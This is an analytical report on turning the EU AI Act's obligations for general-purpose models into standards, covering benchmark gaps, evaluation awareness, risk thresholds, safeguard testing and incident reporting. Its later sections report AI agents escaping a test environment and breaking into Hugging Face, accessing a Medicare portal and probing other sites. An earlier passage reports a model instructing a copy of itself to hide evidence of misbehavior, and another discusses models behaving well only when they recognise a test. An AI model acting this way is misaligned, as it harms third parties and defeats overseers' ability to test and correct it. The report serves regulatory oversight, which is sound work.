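Even a careful procedure can't assess a risk that nobody has built a test for. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well widely used benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities in the Code. They reviewed documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and chose five benchmarks, then added the newer Humanity's Last Exam. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions.

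The researchers used a language model to sort the questions into categories. They first tested three models against labels that experts had assigned to 597 questions by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). It then labeled the whole collection, and a question could count toward several categories.

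| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Processing several modalities, such as text and images | 9,502 |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 |
| Tool use | 191 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
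| Self-reasoning | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research and development | 0 |

Some totals differ slightly between the paper's tables, but not enough to affect the pattern. The paper lists 13 capabilities, while the final Code lists 14 because it also includes capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights.

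Some of the larger numbers overstate the coverage. Most of the questions counted as testing multiple modalities only describe a diagram in words, so they don't test whether a model can process images. A wrong answer to an exam question counts as a hallucination, though it may only show ignorance. Prandi and colleagues report that 88.2% of questions relate to harmful manipulation, but nearly all of these concern hallucination or bias, and just 642 test the ability to manipulate.

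The choice of benchmarks explains part of the gap. The study excluded coding tests such as HumanEval because they had little direct relevance to safety. It also left out SecureBio's tests of biological risk, which its own survey lists as in use at OpenAI and Anthropic, so its results don't show that dangerous capabilities go untested. They do show that a provider can't meet Article 55(1)(a) by submitting its scores on popular general benchmarks, however many questions those contain. The AI Office would learn more about cyber risk from thirty well-designed hacking tasks than from 100,000 exam questions.

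Newer tests address some of the empty categories. METR's tasks test whether a model can independently complete software work that would take a skilled person hours. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning in new environments, but GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% leaves little room to distinguish stronger models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

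This last test comes closer to the Code's concern with loss of control than anything in the six benchmarks, but it is still one company's test of its own models. A result of 0% also needs a reported sample size, because a model that never oversteps in 100 independent runs could still have a true rate as high as about 3%. For the categories with no questions, a European standard could describe what a good test must achieve, but someone would first have to build such a test.

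### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. It threatens external validity, because if a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its test results are misleading about how it will behave in use. The Code lists a model's ability to know "if it is being evaluated" among the capabilities that may create systemic risk.

A model's ability to recognize tests can greatly distort a measurement. Suppose a hypothetical model exceeds its authority in 50% of the cases it takes as real, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of the tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 5%, a tenth of the real one. Nobody can yet supply reliable figures for actual models. Evaluators can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but the International Network cautions that a model may be aware of a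 test without writing so. How to measure this unstated awareness remains an open research question.

METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this conduct was so easy to detect. It would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra's fall from 48% to 0% on OpenAI's test could reflect better training, as OpenAI believes, or better recognition of such tests, and the score alone doesn't show which.

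A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts tests of capability less than tests of propensity. A model that detects a hacking test still has to solve the task, so awareness distorts the result only if the model deliberately underperforms. In a test of whether a model obeys limits, awareness may change the behavior that the evaluator wants to observe.

A standard could require evaluators to search the model's reasoning for signs of awareness and report how often they appear, as the International Network already advises. It could also require them to compare behavior in runs with and without such signs, though neither method would be conclusive. METR argues that testing before release cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A standard for evaluating propensities would therefore need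 to draw on monitoring inside the company and after release, as well as testing.

### Existing evaluation standards

The published international standards help least with the tests themselves. Raza and colleagues survey several from ISO and IEC, the international standards organizations:

- ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines the vocabulary of trustworthiness.
- ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages AI.
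- ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk.
- ISO/IEC 38507 concerns how an organization governs its use of AI.

They observe that such frameworks typically prescribe no unified set of metrics for language models and agents. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, doesn't prescribe one either. None of these documents would help an evaluator decide whether a model can substantially help with a cyberattack.

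JTC 21's work on accuracy and robustness concerns whether a high-risk system performs its task properly, so it is less relevant here than it appears. A provider of a model with systemic risk has to find out whether the model could do serious harm, and a model may be more dangerous because it answers questions about pathogens more accurately. The measures also fit agents badly, since agents pursue a goal through many actions with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that accuracy, consistency and robustness are conceptually ill-suited to agents, though robustness comes closest to the relevant concerns.

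Guidance from government institutes is more useful. NIST has published a draft on evaluation practice, AI 800-2, and the International Network builds on it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers how to find the upper limit of a model's abilities, which ordinary benchmark instructions tend to neglect. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code and shows how a developer might write such rules into its own policy.

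Raza and colleagues go furthest toward a performance standard. They convert results into five bands, from "unacceptable" to "excellent", and add fixed limits. For example, a system that takes unsafe actions in 20% or more of cases falls into the lowest band for safety. An inspector could apply such a rule without much judgment. But they acknowledge that they have not yet validated the framework in practice, and it mainly assesses finished systems. Prandi and colleagues also found that several of its suggested benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, contain almost nothing on the gravest risks.

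The best candidate for adoption is the International Network's document together with AI 800-2. The EU belongs to the Network, and the document refers to the Code's requirements on validity and reproducibility. European standards bodies could turn much of it into a process standard for planning, running and reporting tests. They would have to replace many recommendations with requirements, because an evaluator can follow an instruction to "document and justify" a setting and still choose a poor one.

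They would also have to add a great deal. The Network's document excludes red-teaming, although the Act requires adversarial testing. It also leaves out propensities, human uplift studies and the problems specific to testing agents, for which it refers evaluators to other guidance. The Code's preamble suggests that, in the meantime, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the Code's provisions. The Network is not a standards body, so its document probably doesn't qualify, but a provider that follows it has a good argument that its methods are current.

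Publishing the test tasks in a European standard could also make them less useful. If the standard printed a set of hacking tasks, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer be a reliable measure of the models' abilities. A food laboratory can publish its test for lead because publication does not make the test less accurate. The standard for AI models would therefore have to describe how to build, check and replace a task set, while an institution outside the companies kept the tasks secret. The AI Office could keep them itself or appoint a public institute to do so. Providers would then have to accept that they cannot run the decisive test before the evaluator does.

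## Standardizing systemic risk assessment and mitigation

A provider needs more than a test score to decide whether it may release a model. If a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, the provider still has to work out who could use that ability, how much harm they could do, and whether its safeguards would stop them. Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act does not specify how to do this or how much risk is acceptable. The Code sets out a process that signatories must complete before they place a model on the market, but it largely lets each signatory decide how much risk to accept.

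### The Code's cycle

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the commitments that make up the cycle.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Framework (Commitment 1) | The company's current and planned models | Risk tiers, planned safeguards and trigger points for checks |
| Identification (Commitment 2) | Four risks named in the Code and a search for others | A list of systemic risks, with scenarios for each |
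| Analysis (Commitment 3) | Scenarios, test results, outside research and monitoring data | An estimate of the probability and severity of harm |
| Acceptance (Commitment 4) | The estimates, the company's own tiers and a safety margin | A decision to proceed or not |
| Mitigation (Commitment 5) | Risks that the company needs to reduce | Safeguards, followed by a new assessment |
| Model Report (Commitment 7) | Results and reasoning from every step | A justification for the AI Office |

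A signatory defines its tiers in its framework and describes in general terms the safeguards each tier would require. It also estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached, as a range of dates or a probability distribution. During development, it runs quick checks at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training computation.

At least every 12 months after release, the company must assess whether the framework is still adequate and list any cases in which the company did not follow it. A serious incident can bring this deadline forward.

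### Identifying the risks

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps to cause attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier for malicious people to develop.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
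- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

To find other systemic risks, a signatory lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, harm to public mental health and the concentration of power. The signatory then checks each risk against the Act's definition of systemic risk, including whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. It also considers whether the harm would come quickly or be hard to reverse, and which features of the model could cause it.

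Two companies can follow this procedure and end up with different lists of risks. For example, one company could drop the risk of users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot because weaker models can cause it too, so it is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Another could keep it because a more capable model may be more persuasive. A standard can't remove this kind of disagreement, but it could require companies to record every risk they considered and why they dropped any of them. The Code only requires companies to describe their identification process.

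### Analysis and acceptance

For each risk on its list, the company writes scenarios, such as a criminal group using the model to attack hospital software. It gathers information from model tests, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and other sources. It then uses risk modelling to trace the steps by which the harm could occur and see where the model would help cause it.

Finally, the company estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. Under the Code, the company can express this estimate as a word such as "moderate", a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or percentages and sums in euros. The AI Office can't compare one company's "moderate" with another's unless both use the word in the same way. A standard could define these terms, for example by reserving "unlikely" for annual probabilities below a stated percentage. Companies would still need judgment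 to choose a term, but everyone would know what it meant.

Measure 4.1, on risk acceptance, lets providers choose their own thresholds, and the Code mainly regulates the form these take. For the four named risks, the tiers must be measurable, be based on model capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other risks, a provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The provider must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable and add a safety margin for uncertainty about the model, the tests and the safeguards. The Code does not specify an acceptable level of risk or the size of the margin.

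Signatories define their criteria beforehand, but they may update their frameworks if they explain the change in a log and give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days. A company under commercial pressure could therefore still raise a threshold before a release, though it could not hide the change from the AI Office. CSET's argument that predefined criteria prevent companies from flexibly adjusting their tolerance at that stage is somewhat too strong.

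In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions it has little power over and can't easily compare. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, such as what a company means by "safe" and when it stops testing. Companies would still make these choices freely but would have to disclose them. This could be a useful early standard, because a committee could agree on what companies must disclose without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

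### Three companies' thresholds

The frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2025 show how much such definitions can differ. All three included a threshold for help with biological weapons. Companies revise these documents often, so the table illustrates kinds of definition and may not match the current rules.

| Company and threshold | Who receives help | What the help leads to |
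|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | They can create known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | They can make or obtain weapons and deploy them |
| Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift 1" | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

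OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds by what a person could do with the model's help. Google DeepMind uses expected harm, which also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how many others they would hurt. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a known pathogen from 1% to 2%. OpenAI would have to decide whether that is "meaningful" assistance, and Anthropic would have to decide whether the model helps "significantly". Google DeepMind's assessment could change if more people attempted such attacks, even if the model stayed the same.

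These thresholds therefore don't fit on one numerical scale unless the companies agree on how to convert help into harm. A standard could still allow a rougher comparison by requiring each company to specify the skill of the person it has in mind, the type of weapon, and the amount of help as measured in a common test. The AI Office could then tell whether one company's threshold is stricter than another's on a given point, even if it could not rank the thresholds overall.

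The companies also differed in which risks they covered. Google DeepMind had a threshold for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI did not track persuasion as a category in its 2025 framework. The Code requires tiers for manipulation, so a signatory can't leave it out.

### Safeguards and how to test them

The Code lists examples of safeguards without ranking them. A company can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor inputs and outputs, or give only vetted users access. The safeguards it chooses must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and suit the way it releases the model. For instance, a filter on the company's servers is useless against someone who has downloaded the model and runs it elsewhere.

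Evaluations must also cover safeguards. The more a company's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company must test it. The company must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got around it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change.

The Code doesn't specify how to measure effectiveness, and the share of harmful requests blocked can be a misleading measure. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests. If an attacker can submit 100 versions of a request, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Banning the attacker's account after five attempts would reduce that chance to about 5%, unless the attacker can open new accounts.

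A standard should therefore require measuring how often attackers complete a harmful task, not just the share of requests that a filter blocks. It could specify the attackers' skill, working time, budget and number of accounts, and what counts as success. This seems more achievable than a standard on acceptable risk, because a committee could agree on how to test a safeguard without agreeing on how good it has to be.

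### The Model Report

The signatory gives the AI Office its reasoning in a Safety and Security Model Report, normally by the time it releases the model. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide an interim report without delay. The signatory does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

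In the report, the company must justify why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and describe the conditions under which this justification would fail. It must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities. This comparison is especially useful to a regulator because the more a company relies on its safeguards, the more the risk rises if someone defeats them. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report at least every six months. The public may see only a summary, which signatories must publish if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

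### An illustrative calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company finds that its model could help people with basic laboratory training to make a known pathogen. It estimates that:

- two groups a year attempt this
- each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model
- the model without safeguards triples that chance
- one success causes 10,000 deaths on average
- the safeguards remove 90% of the risk that the model adds

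Without the model, the expected harm is 2 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 20 deaths a year. The model raises this to 60 if it has no safeguards, so it adds 40. With safeguards, it adds 4. The company's framework has a tier for models that at least double a novice's chance of success, and the company accepts a model in that tier only if it adds fewer than 5 expected deaths a year. The company therefore can't release the model without safeguards, but may release it with them if it considers the gap between 4 and 5 a sufficient safety margin.

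The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at the company's estimates.

| Input | Range | Expected deaths added per year, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 to 4 | 2 to 8 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.01% to 1% | 0.4 to 40 |
| Factor by which the model raises that chance | 1.5 to 5 | 1 to 8 |
| Share of the added risk that safeguards remove | 99% to 50% | 0.4 to 20 |
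| Deaths per success | 100 to 1,000,000 | 0.04 to 400 |

The number of deaths per success affects the result most, because the calculation multiplies its inputs and this one has the widest range relative to its size. Tests of the model can narrow only the estimates of the factor by which it helps and, if they include the safeguards, the share of risk those safeguards remove. They don't reduce the uncertainty about how many people an epidemic would kill.

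Every range in the table also crosses the limit of 5, so a company that wants to release the model could choose a favorable value for almost any input and defend it. A standard could limit this freedom by setting reference values for the inputs that do not depend on a company's model, namely the number of attempts, the chance of success without AI and the deaths per success. These values might be wrong, but every company would use them, so results would differ only because of the companies' models and safeguards.

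### What a laboratory trial found

Evidence on how much models help is scarce. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use mid-2025 language models, and the others had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the workflow, which was the primary endpoint, compared with 6.6% of the group without them.

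If the groups were about equal in size, this means roughly four people in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favor of the internet group to 6 points in favor of the group with models, so the result is compatible with no effect and also with models nearly doubling the success rate. An analysis of the individual tasks estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

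In the example, the result depends heavily on the risk model. If the factor of 1.4 applied to the whole project, the company's model would fall below the tier, which starts at a doubling. But the trial measured the factor per task. Five independent steps with a 25% chance of success each give about a 0.1% chance of completing all five. If the model raises each step's chance by a factor of 1.4, to 35%, the overall chance rises to about 0.5%, more than five times the original. Even with safeguards, the model would then add about 9 expected deaths a year, and the company could not release it.

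The trial gives no sign that the help accumulates like this, but it had too few complete successes to rule it out. The models it tested are also well over a year old. The trial's method will probably be more useful for a standard than its numbers, though it would take a larger trial to detect a moderate effect on a rare outcome.

### Quantitative risk models

Researchers have begun to make such calculations using expert estimates. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, surveyed specialists on the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models and suppliers had to screen orders for synthetic DNA. These figures have the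 form the Code needs because they estimate risk before and after safeguards, but they are opinions about an event too rare for its probability to be calculated from past cases.

The nonprofit SaferAI published a more detailed method in December 2025 and applied it to cyberattacks. The method divides an attack into steps, estimates the chance of success without AI, and uses benchmark scores to estimate how much a model would improve that chance. A simulation then combines the steps to estimate a range of possible damage. The weakest part is using benchmark scores to make estimates about real attacks, because this relies on the judgment of experts and of language models used in their place.

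Cyberattacks are probably the best place to start, because they happen often enough for companies to check some estimates against records of past damage. Loss of control is the hardest of the four named risks to quantify, because there are no past cases from which to estimate its probability or harm.

### Similarly safe models

A company does not have to repeat the full procedure for every model. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can rely on the comparison with Opus. The clause suits the chapter, whose chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to the Future of Life Institute.

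A company can skip external evaluation and some of the reporting for a new model if the following conditions are met. The AI Office must have received the reference model's Model Report, unless that model predates the Code. The company must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario, score higher on relevant benchmarks or have known differences that would materially increase the risk.

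The clause allows companies to disregard "minor increases" in capability if they do not materially increase the risk. These increases could add up over several releases. Suppose each new model scores two points higher than the last and serves as the reference for the next. After five releases, the score has risen by ten points, even though each increase seemed minor. The Code may not allow this, since a reference model normally needs a full assessment. A standard could rule it out by requiring companies to compare each new model with the last one that received a full assessment without exemptions.

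### Marginal risk

Marginal-risk clauses also depend on a comparison, but with a competitor's model that may be unsafe. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the other developer. The Safety and Security chapter contains no marginal-risk clause.

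In the invented example, suppose a competitor has already released an unprotected model that adds 40 expected deaths a year. Because attackers can already use that model, a second unprotected model might add only 2 more, below the limit of 5. But if the competitor fixed its safeguards or withdrew its model, attackers would switch to the second model, which would then account for nearly all of the 40. If both companies release unprotected models on this reasoning, neither would prevent many deaths by being the first to add safeguards.

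In July 2026, the AI Office limited these clauses to exceptional circumstances, but accounts differ on how strict the limits are. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* mentions only "appropriate safeguards" as a further condition. Digital Magazin, which dates the AI Office's account of the meeting to 3 August, describes stricter conditions. In its reading, a company must document which competing model it uses as a reference and which checks it will still carry out, and the AI Office can reject this evidence.

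The stricter reading fits the Code better. Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed only if the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and a dangerous model is no less capable because a competitor was careless. If a standard did allow marginal-risk arguments, it would need to require a common test for both models and an expiry date for each argument, so that a company had to reassess its own model when the competitor's changed.

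### What could carry over from high-risk systems

JTC 21's risk management standard for high-risk systems supports Article 9 of the AI Act, which describes risk management as a cycle. The provider identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them, reduces them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. A standard for general-purpose AI models could adopt much of this structure, including its terms and records.

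The content of Article 9 is harder to transfer to general-purpose models because it starts from a system's intended purpose. The provider of a CV-sorting tool knows roughly who will use it and can count how often it wrongly rejects qualified women. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its gravest risks come from rare events, often caused by people trying to defeat the safeguards. Past error rates are a poor guide to what those people will achieve.

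One rule in Article 9 would improve on the Code. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the risks that remain, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. For a language model, this could mean removing detailed material on making pathogens from the training data before relying on a filter that an attacker might bypass. The provider would first have to check how much useful biology the model loses, since the Code encourages safeguards that preserve beneficial capabilities.

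## Standardizing serious incident reporting

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (text as published by Mishcon de Reya). They must report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI.

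### A definition written for systems

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident for the whole Act. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
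- serious harm to property or the environment

Industry has criticized the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. Applying it to models raises further problems, beginning with the word "system". A model needs software to run, so almost every incident involves a system, but that system often belongs to another company. If a bank's chatbot misleads customers, the bank sees the complaints, while the model's provider sees only a stream of requests. If the bank runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the provider doesn't see the requests either.

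The definition also leaves out events that matter most for these models, because it requires that harm has already occurred, while much of the concern about systemic risk is about future harm. The theft of a model's parameters or a model's escape from its test environment may cause none of the four listed harms at first.

The definition also refers to "an AI system" in the singular. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems for assuming that an incident involves one system and one occurrence. Its example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other until prices rose, though no company had arranged it. An investigator could inspect each algorithm and find no malfunction.

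The definition is, by contrast, very broad on fundamental rights. It does not require the infringement to be serious, so a literal reading could cover a minor breach of data protection law. The Commission's draft guidance narrows this to infringements that significantly interfere with protected rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The industry group BSA (2025) also wants reporting to focus on serious harms. But the draft guidance covers Article 73, the reporting duty for high-risk systems, and the European Commission (2025) expressly left model providers' reporting duty out of it.

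### Commitment 9 of the Code

Under the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories look for incidents through post-release monitoring and in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell downstream providers, users and others how to report an incident to the signatory or to the authorities.

The initial report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also states what the company has done or will do, and what it recommends that the authorities do. The deadline depends on the harm:

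| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights (the model's parameters) and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

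The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm. It may miss a deadline only in exceptional circumstances.

Until an incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. It submits a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and by then it must have analyzed the root cause, including the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. It keeps the records for at least five years. The Code doesn't limit how long an incident may stay unresolved, so a slow investigation can delay the final report for as long as the company keeps sending updates.

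Signatories also recognize in the Code that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm alliance act legal compares this with the GDPR, under which reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to sanctions. The alliance doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches can be read strictly or broadly. A breach is not among the harms in Article 3(49), and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence over its own. On the strict reading, a signatory therefore has to report a breach only if it also caused one of the four harms, and the Code only shortens the deadline for such cases. On the broad reading, a signatory has to report any serious breach. The broad reading explains why the Code names the theft of model weights, which seldom causes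 one of those harms immediately, and it fits the Code's instruction to interpret measures in light of their purpose. The strict reading is probably correct about what the Act requires, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. However, a signatory that relied on the strict reading would have trouble claiming that it had followed the Code.

### One event, several duties

Three other EU laws may also require reports of the same event. The NIS2 directive covers the cybersecurity of organizations in important sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices, and its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. The GDPR requires notice of personal data breaches.

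| Rule | Who reports, and what triggers the duty | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c), as the Code applies it | Provider of a model with systemic risk; serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system; serious incident with an established or reasonably likely link to the system | 2, 10 or 15 days | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
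| NIS2 | Covered organization; incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | National cybersecurity response team or authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer; vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or severe incident affecting a product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report later | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
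| GDPR | Organization that decides how to use the data; personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours where feasible | Data protection authority |

Article 73 resembles the Code most closely. *AI popełniła poważny błąd*, an article on the Polish legal news site Infor.pl, explains that the provider of a high-risk system cannot delay reporting until it is certain of the cause. Unlike both, NIS2 covers incidents that *could* cause severe harm.

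Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to break into a European cloud company through an unknown flaw in a commercial program, and copies a hospital's patient records. The cloud company, the hospital and the program's manufacturer all discover this at 9:00 on Monday. The cloud company must send an early warning under NIS2 by 9:00 on Tuesday, and the hospital must do the same if the incident is significant for its own services. The manufacturer has the same deadline under the Cyber Resilience Act. The hospital must notify the data protection authority by 9:00 on Thursday.

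The company that provides the agent's model may not learn for weeks that its model was involved. The Code's five-day reporting period starts only then, and by that time the other companies may have sent several reports without knowing which model the agent used. Article 73 would also apply if the break-in caused a high-risk system, such as software that prioritizes emergency patients, to malfunction.

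The AI Act limits double reporting for some high-risk systems whose providers already report under equivalent EU laws, but Article 55 has no such rule for models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get secret information that would help them in the test. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. This incident was not a near miss, because the models actually broke into another company's systems.

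Under the broad reading of the Code, the break-in was clearly reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear whether it was reportable under Article 3(49). According to Hardwareluxx, the intrusion did not affect other customer-facing models, datasets and packages. OpenAI might still have had to report it if the damage to Hugging Face's infrastructure counts as serious harm to property, or if the breach exposed personal data. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

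OpenAI appears to have met the deadline. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly attributed it to its own models on 21 July, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Even if OpenAI had known of its models' role on 16 July, it would have had until 21 July to report, though the deadline would have been earlier if it had known sooner. A Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had sent a notification (Swissinfo, *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). Commission officials later said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before their incidents became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

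The Act excludes research and testing "prior to" a model's release on the market, but this exclusion does not cover the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. Whether it covers the unreleased model is more debatable. Under Recital 115, providers should report if "the development or use" of a model causes a serious incident, and the Code's commitment covers the entire life of a model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) adds that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly. But the exclusion is in an article of the Act, and a recital cannot override it. If only the unreleased model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a serious argument that it owed no report.

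Anthropic's case shows a weakness in counting the reporting deadline from when a company learns of an incident. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had accessed outside organizations. A company that never searched its records might never have to report similar intrusions, although the Code requires signatories to keep track of incidents.

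### The Medicare portal and other cases

In June 2026, OpenAI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. Unless the agents caused other serious harm, OpenAI probably did not have to report the incident under the Act. The definition of a serious incident refers to obligations under Union law, but Australian health records are protected by Australian law. Access alone would also not be a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. However, Article 55 contains no exception for incidents outside the EU, and a model that behaves this way in Australia might do the same in Europe.

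On the broad reading of the Code, the five days would have started when OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement in August and ended no later than 5 September. If OpenAI had told the AI Office on the same day as the Australian government, it would have been late. Under a 15-day deadline, notice that day would have been on time only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI notified the AI Office at all.

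If OpenAI was using the agents internally rather than testing them, the research exclusion might not help it. If the agents ran on a model already on the market, OpenAI would already have to meet the obligations in Article 55. If the model was unreleased, OpenAI's obligations would depend largely on whether the internal use counted as placing it on the market.

Two other cases concern conduct that was less serious or harder to prove. Between May and July, 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made 14,666 edits to the German website DseWiki, according to independent researchers. The agents used the site as a notice board, and some tested its security flaws. Researchers also reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm attempts to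 exploit vulnerabilities.

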